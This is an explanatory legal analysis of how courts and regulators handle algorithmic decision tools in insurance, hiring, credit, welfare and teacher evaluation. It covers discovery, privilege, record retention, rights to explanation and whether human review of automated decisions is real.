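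UnitedHealth first asked for discovery to be limited to the eight named patients until the court had ruled on their cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, because the evidence about them overlapped with the evidence about everyone else, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) records. On 9 March 2026 she went through the patients' remaining requests, in an order published by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026):

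| UnitedHealth had to produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, design, approval and use | Its source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
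| Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records of the staff who recommend this care | The disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |

Some of the material goes back to January 2017, although UnitedHealth says it did not use nH Predict until July 2019. Elkins wanted the patients to be able to compare practice before and after the tool came into use. She cited a 2024 Senate report that, by her account, found the insurer's denial rate for such claims more than doubled after it began using the tool.

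UnitedHealth objected that the requests wrongly assumed it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. Elkins left that dispute for later. The documents she ordered could settle it either way, since a design paper might describe nH Predict as a planning aid for nurses or as a way to replace doctors' judgment.

The patients claim that nH Predict took the place of a doctor. Staff incentives and approval papers are much better evidence of who decided than the source code, because a program can replace a doctor whether its predictions are good or bad. If the patients claimed instead that nH Predict systematically underestimated the care that disabled patients need, its data and rules would matter much more.

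This also explains most of the contrast with *Mobley*. UnitedHealth objected that the requests about its review board were irrelevant, so Elkins did not have to decide whether privilege applied. Her order therefore does not conflict with Beeler's or establish that a company must always disclose its internal AI reviews. If UnitedHealth's lawyers had run the board to give legal advice, the company could have made Workday's argument.

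The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and the companies until 29 July 2027 to seek judgment without a trial. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No judge in either case has decided whether the tool was sound.

### Keeping tests private and relying on them

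Workday kept its tests private partly because it had not told the court that they showed its tools to be fair. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who uses favourable results in its defence puts the privilege over the underlying data at risk. A company generally cannot show a judge its conclusion and withhold the work behind it. It also cannot easily disclose a good year's results and withhold a bad year's, because under the Federal Rules of Evidence a deliberate disclosure can waive privilege over undisclosed material on the same subject where fairness requires it.

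Suppose Calder's lawyers commission a privileged test that finds no gap between men and women. When the worker sues, Calder can keep the test private and defend itself without it, or produce it and let her expert examine the data, the method and probably other related tests. If the test had found a gap, Calder would keep it private, and the worker might never learn about it. Judges generally do not let a jury assume that privileged material is damaging, but Calder would still have no test to offer as evidence of due care.

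Under California's 2025 employment regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence. The quality of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them are also relevant. Workday faces claims under the California statute that these regulations interpret.

The best argument for privilege is that it encourages candid testing. In *Upjohn* the Supreme Court wanted to promote "full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients", so that companies would find out about their own lawbreaking and stop it. A developer that expects to give every bad result to its opponents may test less often, choose tests it is sure to pass, or write vague reports. Privilege lets the developer's lawyers ask for the worst case in writing.

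American courts have been unwilling to extend this argument beyond legal advice. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to shield a shipping company's routine safety reviews from disclosure. The judges reasoned that companies have their own incentives to prevent accidents and will seldom stop inspecting because a claimant might read the report. Developers likewise want to know whether their products work, and their customers ask them about it.

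Keeping test results secret also limits their usefulness. If only people who need the results for legal advice may see them, the engineers who could fix the tool may be excluded, although the lawyers can tell them what to change. Employers who rent the tool don't see the results either, and Strydom advises them to gather their own evidence that their screening is fair.

The *Mobley* order weakens the argument that privilege leaves the facts available because claimants can test the tool themselves, since it also left the applicants to seek the data from employers one at a time. Each part of the ruling is defensible separately, but together they do more harm to the claimants. Courts could reduce that harm by protecting a lawyer's analysis of legal risk while treating a product's measured pass rates as facts, but Beeler did not make that distinction.

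Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from the tests they run for regulators. A company that does so can show a court the regulatory tests. But it could also run the privileged test first and commission the regulatory one only once it knows the tool will pass, so a judge should ask when each test took place and whether there were others. A testing schedule fixed in advance would make this kind of selective testing harder.

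### How long organisations must keep records

The main retention periods differ a good deal:

| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC regulations | Private employers: applications and other hiring records | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later; after a discrimination charge, relevant records until the case ends |
| Regulation B | Lenders: the application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice and reasons given | 25 months after notice of the decision; 12 months for business credit, with exceptions |
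| California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025 | Employers: applications, selection criteria and automated-decision system data | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers: automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers: technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

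The EU's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

California's rule suits algorithms best because it covers a system's inputs, its outputs, and the data used to build or customise it for a particular employer. The EEOC's rule covers the records an employer makes or keeps, so Calder must preserve a score it has stored but does not have to record which version of the model produced it. The European rule covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a deployer may have nothing to keep if the developer holds the logs.

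A one-year retention period is long enough for most individual complaints, because an American worker must usually file a charge with the EEOC within 180 or 300 days. It is too short for a case like *Mobley*, in which the proposed classes cover six years of applications. An employer that lawfully deleted its files after a year may have nothing left on people who applied in 2021. Employers subject to European data protection law cannot solve this by storing everything indefinitely, because that law forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need.

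Missing records can count against the organisation that should have kept them. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that a claimant or agency may infer a disparate impact from an employer's failure to keep data on it. The Uniform Guidelines allow federal agencies to draw that inference when the employer also employs few people from the group concerned. But when a party loses electronic records it should have preserved, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable only if the party meant to keep the other side from using them.

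Calder can settle much of this in its contract. CDF Labor Law suggests that employers negotiate rights to their own applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias tests, and specify the vendor's obligations in lawsuits and official inquiries. Calder would also benefit from a right to the model's version history. But a right to the test results may be of little use if the vendor's lawyers run the tests, because the vendor would risk losing privilege by sharing them.

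### Proposed Rule 707

A judge may still exclude a record that a party has obtained. In federal court, a party can currently authenticate the output of a computer process by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. If an expert testifies, the party must also show under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence that, more likely than not, the testimony would help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied.

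Proposed Rule 707 would extend this test to some evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to Law360, it would cover "machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it, but not the output of "basic scientific instruments". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that a party could no longer rely on the more lenient rule for authenticating a process. Whoever relied on the output would have to prove it reliable, which is nearly the reverse of the English presumption that computers work.

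Rule 707 might change little in the worker's case. If Calder offered her score of 57 as proof that she was a weak candidate, it would have to show that the tool is reliable. But an employer defending a test normally calls an expert, so Rule 702 applies anyway. If she offered the score only to show what the tool did to her, she would not be asking the court to accept it as accurate, and Rule 707 probably would not apply.

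Rule 707 is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judicial panel that drafts changes to those rules, published it for comment in 2025, then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 7 May 2026 lists options including revising the proposal, seeking another round of comments and studying it further. Such changes need Supreme Court approval and then go to Congress, so the rule could not take effect before December 2027. A second round of comments would delay it by at least another year.

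## Reasons a person can check and contest

Calder Freight could keep every record of the worker's application and still tell her only that she was unsuccessful. If she asks for an explanation, she might get any of these:

- A general description. The tool compares CVs with those of past supervisors and scores them out of 100, and recruiters open the files that score 60 or more.
- The reasons for her result. She lost points for a two-year gap in employment.
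- A counterfactual, meaning a change that would have led to a different result. Without the gap, she would have scored 62.
- The means to recompute her score. She, or an expert acting for her, gets her inputs and enough of the model to check that 57 is right.

The reasons or the counterfactual would let her see that the tool misread her two years of caring for a parent as unemployment, but the general description would not. If the software had added up her points wrongly, someone would have to recompute the score to find out. Rulings on explanation that seem to conflict often concern different items on this list.

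### Houston's teachers

From 2011 Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to students' progress in standardised tests. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the federal district court in Houston described the method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017):

1. The software company SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for that grade or course.
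2. It divided the result by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate.
3. The answer put the teacher in one of five bands, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (less than −2).

If a teacher's students grew 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.6, she would get a score of −1.9 and a rating of "below". With more test data the standard error might fall to 1.4, and the same 3 points would give her a score of −2.1 and a rating of "well below". From 2012 to 2014, student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district also made low value-added scores grounds for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

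SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. Because SAS compared every teacher's students with other students, nobody could verify one score without the data behind all of them. The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, and the rerun could change everyone else's scores.

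Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. The appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger argument than the controllers, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine in urine, while academics dispute whether value-added scores measure good teaching. The district replied that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not use those secrets to violate its employees' rights. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

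The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Smith denied the district summary judgment on the procedural claim, which would then have gone to trial, but he did not find that any teacher's score was wrong. He dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had accepted that there was fairly good evidence the scores tracked teachers' effect on test results. The district could therefore be justified in adopting a method that was still unfair to a teacher who had no way to check her score.

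The district stopped calculating value-added scores in 2016 and settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over the scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, by the teachers' union AFT. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 in legal fees. Earlier federal challenges to value-added scores had failed, according to *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020), whose second author was an expert witness for the Houston teachers. In two of the failed cases that Smith discussed, from Florida and Tennessee, the challengers had argued that the method was irrational, and he rejected the same argument in Houston.

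### Idaho's letters and the assessment manual

Idaho's budget tool relied on bad data, but the state lost an earlier round of the same lawsuit because of its letters to recipients. In 2011 the state changed the tool, many people's care budgets fell, and the letters gave only the new amount. Idaho argued that a lower budget took nothing away until officials refused a particular service. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because the budget caps the services a person can receive. It held that the letters violated both the Medicaid rules and due process, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, which protects claimants until a court decides the case.

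Idaho had meanwhile drafted a longer letter that listed changes in the person's assessment, the tool and state law, and attributed the new budget to a combination of them. The federal Medicaid agency found this draft acceptable, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected it in 2014. The state had attached the person's answers for both years so that she could compare them, but some answers did not affect the budget. Judge Winmill wrote that participants would have to "do the math and hope" that they had found the state's actual reasons. He required a brief summary of what had changed for that person, including any change in the tool's formulas or amounts. The Ninth Circuit declined to review this part of the case.

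Idaho could have met this requirement easily, because its tool only added and subtracted. If the only change to a participant's budget had been a cut in the amount for help with toileting from $4,000 to $3,100, the state could have said so in one sentence. However, the hearing officer had no power to change a budget, so a participant who found an error could not get it corrected at the appeal hearing.

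Idaho later considered using the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. In 2023 the state asked the court for permission to withhold the manual. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that barring recipients from seeing it unconditionally, even during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents them. She did not order the state to publish it. According to *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023), the parties could agree on conditions for disclosing the manual, or give participants independent assessors who had it and could testify about it. The state could also choose another tool.

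### Why a lender said no

Regulation B entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the principal reasons for the decision, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to be helpful. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

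The commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a system awards points. The lender can compare the borrower's points with the average for people who just passed or with the average for all applicants. With invented figures, the methods can produce different answers:

| Factor | Borrower | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70 | 80 | 95 |
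| Card balances compared with limits | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 42 | 44 |

Compared with people who just passed, the rejected applicant falls furthest short on card balances, by 15 points. Compared with everyone, he falls furthest short on missed payments, by 25 points. Both answers are accurate and the lender may use either method, but he would learn more about how to qualify from the comparison with people who just passed.

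Machine learning made the duty to give specific reasons harder to meet, because a lender may not know which of hundreds of inputs mattered. The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a model's complexity did not excuse them from this duty. It added in a second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), that checking the closest item on its sample form was not enough if that item was not the real reason.

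The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), among 67 documents withdrawn that day (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the Bureau said it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and gave no specific objection to either circular. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, lists both as withdrawn and shows no replacement.

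The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which still apply, and the circulars were never binding. The borrower can therefore still sue over a false or vague reason, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) has explained how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But the Bureau has said that during its review it will not prioritise action against companies that depart from the old guidance.

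From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require more than the federal notice. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

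### The EU Court on credit scores

Credit agencies in Europe used to argue that they only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main agency, took this position when a rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated the score. It described its method in outline but kept the weights secret. The applicant could not get a full explanation from the lender, which did not know the method, or from the agency, which denied making a decision.

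In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA calculates a person's credit score, the calculation is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with that person. The Court did not settle how much SCHUFA must explain, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If Calder operated in the EU, the ruling could also apply to its developer, because recruiters never open files that score below 60.

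In February 2025, the EU Court addressed what the explanation should contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a proper explanation, and the court that had to enforce that ruling referred the question to the EU Court. The enforcing court's expert had proposed giving her the data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of other people's scores to check hers against.

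The Court of Justice of the European Union required less than this in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Under the data protection regulation, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have altered the result, but that simply handing over an algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. It also said that complexity does not excuse an agency from explaining, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why its assessment differed from what it had told her.

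A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The customer may never receive the formula, but a regulator or court can examine it. This examination matters in her case because the explanation was clear but apparently false, and she could not have established that from the explanation alone.

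Both judgments interpret EU law and leave the national courts to decide the disputes.

### SyRI and Loomis

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different agencies and flag people for investigation of possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. It kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

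In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check the government's account of what kind of model it used, or whether it had removed the risk of bias against the poorer neighbourhoods where it had used the system. They struck down the legislation because its safeguards, including transparency, were too weak for such a large intrusion. They did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or biased. The government did not appeal.

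The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had allowed a score calculated by a secret method in a more serious setting four years earlier. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity because its maker kept the weights secret.

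In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required that any judge who receives a score be warned that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

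The warnings are a weak safeguard because a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still does not know how far to discount it. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Houston school district also argued that its score was only one factor. Smith rejected this because the district had set targets for removing teachers with low scores, and he thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely ignore them. An organisation that relies on *Loomis* therefore needs evidence of how its staff actually use the score.

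The table compares what each authority required:

| Authority | Status | Explanation required | Treated as insufficient or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (2017) | Refusal of summary judgment | Means to verify the score | General description was insufficient |
| Idaho letters (2014–15) | Preliminary injunction | Reasons for this person's new budget | List of possible causes was insufficient |
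| Idaho manual (2023) | Order in a class action | Access to the manual, an independent assessor or similar safeguard | Complete secrecy was unacceptable |
| Regulation B | Federal regulation | Principal reasons for the refusal | A low score was insufficient as a reason |
| SCHUFA (2023) | EU Court interpretation | Left open | Left open |
| Dun & Bradstreet (2025) | EU Court interpretation | Reasons, possibly as a counterfactual | The formula alone was insufficient |
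| SyRI (2020) | Judgment | Enough about the model for a court to verify it | Broad outline was insufficient |
| *Loomis* (2016) | Judgment | Access to inputs, and warnings to the judge | Weights were unnecessary |

### Whether a secret but accurate tool can be sound

Defenders of secret tools can argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients rely on blood tests without understanding the chemistry. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts consider the risk of error across all cases. If a secret tool makes mistakes in 1% of cases and the caseworkers it replaced made them in 10%, banning it will cause more wrong decisions. Developers may also stop investing in tools that rivals can copy.

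Smith did not fully answer this argument. He did not estimate how often SAS miscalculated a score or weigh the cost of rerunning the analysis against the benefit of correcting mistakes, although both are relevant under *Mathews*. He treated the chance to show an error as a minimum owed to every teacher.

But an error rate does not help the people whose scores are wrong. If SAS had miscalculated 1% of 5,000 scores, 50 teachers would have had wrong scores and no way to show it. The comparison with medicine also supports the teachers' case, since a patient who doubts a blood test can ask for another, as the controllers in *Banks* wanted to do.

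Somebody also has to establish that the error rate is 1%. Houston's school district had not checked its scores, and the worst problems with Idaho's data emerged because a lawsuit forced the state to explain them. If nobody outside the vendor can examine a tool, it may still be accurate, but the organisation using it will struggle to prove that.

The risk that people will game a disclosed tool depends on what it measures. A borrower who learns that card balances matter and pays his down has become a better risk. But a fraudster who learns that low water use suggests an empty home can leave a tap running, so a government has more reason to hide a fraud model than a lender has to hide a credit model. Even then, the government can show the model to a judge or an independent expert in confidence, much as the EU Court and Judge Dale allowed. A process can therefore be sound even if claimants cannot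 see the whole tool, provided that someone independent can test it and recompute disputed results.

### Explanations computed after the fact

Many machine-learning models have too many interacting parts for anyone to read reasons directly from them, so developers use separate methods to estimate what drove a result. One popular family uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant 700 and the borrower 640. It gives 690 if only the borrower's income replaces the average, and 680 if only his card balances do. The method averages the effect of each input over both possible orders:

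- Income costs him 10 points if it changes first (700 to 690) and 40 if it changes second (680 to 640), an average of 25.
- Card balances cost him 20 points if they change first (700 to 680) and 50 if they change second (690 to 640), an average of 35.

The two figures add up to the 60 points he lost, and card balances become the main reason. But the result depends on using the average applicant as the starting point, as in the points system above. With hundreds of inputs, the lender can only approximate the calculation, often by running the model on artificial combinations of data. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so popular explanation methods failed to reveal the discrimination. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter most.

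None of the rulings in the table tested such a method. Regulation B should be the easiest to satisfy, since its commentary accepts reasons based on comparisons with averages. The reasons must still be accurate, and the Bureau noted in its 2022 circular that lenders who rely on these approximations need to be able to validate them. A lender could partly do this by entering lower card balances for the borrower in the real model and checking whether his score rises as predicted.

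A counterfactual of this kind would also satisfy the EU Court, because it comes from the model that made the decision. However, many counterfactuals are usually possible, and a company may pick one that hides an embarrassing factor. The judge in the Idaho case objected to making participants guess the state's reasons, so he might accept a computed explanation if the state put it in the letter and could show that it matched the calculation. An agency that first ran the method after a lawsuit began would be in a weaker position.

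Even with an explanation method, Houston's teachers could not have verified their scores. If a bug in SAS's software had produced a wrong score, the method could have described quite accurately how the software reached it. The judges in The Hague also wanted to verify the model, and explanations of single results would not have been enough for that.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Idaho's formula and the lender's points system are both readable, though Idaho's bad data show that a readable model can still be unreliable. If Calder's developer could get nearly the same accuracy from a points system, Calder could send the worker her points for each item. She could then explain that the gap in her CV was not unemployment, and anyone could add up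 the remaining points.

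## Human review as evidence of care

Calder Freight may answer the worker's complaint by saying that people make its hiring decisions. That is true of applicants who score 60 or more, because recruiters open their files, but nobody opened hers. Saying that a person decided suggests due care, and it can help an organisation avoid some legal duties that apply only when a machine decides alone. In the few cases that have tested this claim, judges wanted evidence of what the person did.

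### Uber's two reviewers

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers between 2018 and 2020, telling them they had committed fraud. European data protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, and the drivers argued that software had dismissed them.

Uber replied that the software, which applied dozens of rules, only raised the suspicion of fraud. Two members of its risk team in Kraków then decided whether there was fraud, and their protocols required them to look at other facts first, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021.

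In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, or how they influenced the outcome, and it had not contacted the three drivers. It also could not give examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

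The court accepted that a person had taken part in the fourth driver's case. Uber said that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. An interview is good evidence because the driver can supply facts that the software lacks. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises European regulators' guidance, which requires, as part of its test, that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. An interview does not prove that the interviewer could have done so.

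Uber could probably have met the court's objections with a record of who reviewed each driver's case, what the reviewer read besides the software's output, and how the driver replied. A count of the suspicions that reviewers dismissed would also have helped.

The fourth driver also lost the claim for an explanation of the algorithm, because the court limited that right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. The limit also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, although since the SCHUFA ruling a score can itself count as an automated decision.

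In the linked case against Ola, another ride company, the drivers wanted to know how it calculated "fraud probability scores" and used them to allocate work. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists these scores among the processes that the appeal court treated as automated decisions. In 2021 the District Court had already found that no person took part when Ola deducted money from one driver's earnings, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

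In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers from 2018 to 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, reports that the authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled on the fine.

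Under the authority's 2025 draft guidance, reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The European Commission has proposed loosening the underlying rule.

### Michigan's unemployment system

From October 2013 to August 2015 a computer system called MiDAS decided on its own that thousands of people in Michigan had cheated to obtain unemployment benefits. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. People who sued the state described two faults in particular:

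- **Averaged earnings.** The system could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no earnings.
- **Unread questions.** It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it treated silence as grounds for a finding of fraud.

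The state could then demand repayment and a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its own findings. A first batch of 22,427 automated findings was 93% wrong. Robert Charette reported the fuller results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
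| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The gap suggests that people helped, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, such as those in which the claimant had replied. An agency that told a court "a person looked at this" would have been relying on a process that got more than four findings in ten wrong even with human involvement. A wrong finding of fraud did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money, since people can receive too much by honest mistake.

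The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic findings in August 2015 and made its reforms binding in a federal settlement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In a separate class action, *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled for $20 million. A judge approved the deal on 29 January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people had joined the class, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, but an earlier ruling on filing deadlines had excluded many others.

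A third case, *Cahoo*, was brought against agency officials and the contractors behind MiDAS. In 2019 the federal appeals court for Michigan, assuming the allegations were true, refused the officials immunity from the due process claim. The case never produced a finding that they were liable.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to compare the treatment a doctor billed for with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening a file, and that in two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

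The figure comes from a ProPublica investigation that cited company documents, and no court has found it to be true. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

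Patients suing Cigna alleged that their insurance plans promised a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that the patients' own allegations met this condition because they said doctors were using the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not read the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling let a claim for breach of duty proceed, but it did not establish that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. It rests on the wording of the plans, so an insurer that had promised less might have won.

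A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter, and that Cigna had sent no such letter for three of the patients. The patients alleged that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this. Drozd therefore found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims, and he dismissed their challenge to its use.

Cigna has given the two patients still suing nearly 2.1 million pages. In August 2026 the two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients ask for class certification by 29 October. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

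A review of 1.2 seconds may be long enough for a doctor to confirm that two billing codes do not match, but the doctor then adds nothing to what the software has already done. To judge whether this patient needed this scan, the doctor has to know something about the patient.

### What to measure

An organisation can turn the claim that a person decided into evidence that a court can check:

| Measure | Evidence of real review | Why it can mislead |
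|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers spend long enough to read the file, and longer on hard cases | An open window can record time when nobody is reading |
| Information shown | Logs show that reviewers opened the file, and did not see only a score | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Disagreement with the tool | Reviewers depart from it, with reasons that fit the case | A low rate has more than one explanation |
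| Authority | Reviewers can change the result, and have done so | A written power may be one that nobody dares to use |
| Penalties | Pay, targets and discipline do not depend on agreeing with the tool | Managers may informally question only the people who disagree |

Average review time can hide large differences between files. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 10 files and one second on each of 990, the average is about seven seconds, which describes neither group. A court would learn more from the full distribution of review times, broken down by reviewer and type of case.

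Authority and penalties are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the software's logs. A court can look for them in staff records, such as those UnitedHealth had to produce in the nH Predict case.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose Calder's recruiters review 1,000 of the tool's recommendations and overrule 20 of them. Calder might say that this 2% override rate shows the tool is right 98% of the time. The same figure would result if the tool were wrong 200 times and the recruiters noticed only one error in ten:

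| | Accurate tool, alert reviewers | Poor tool, deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 180 |

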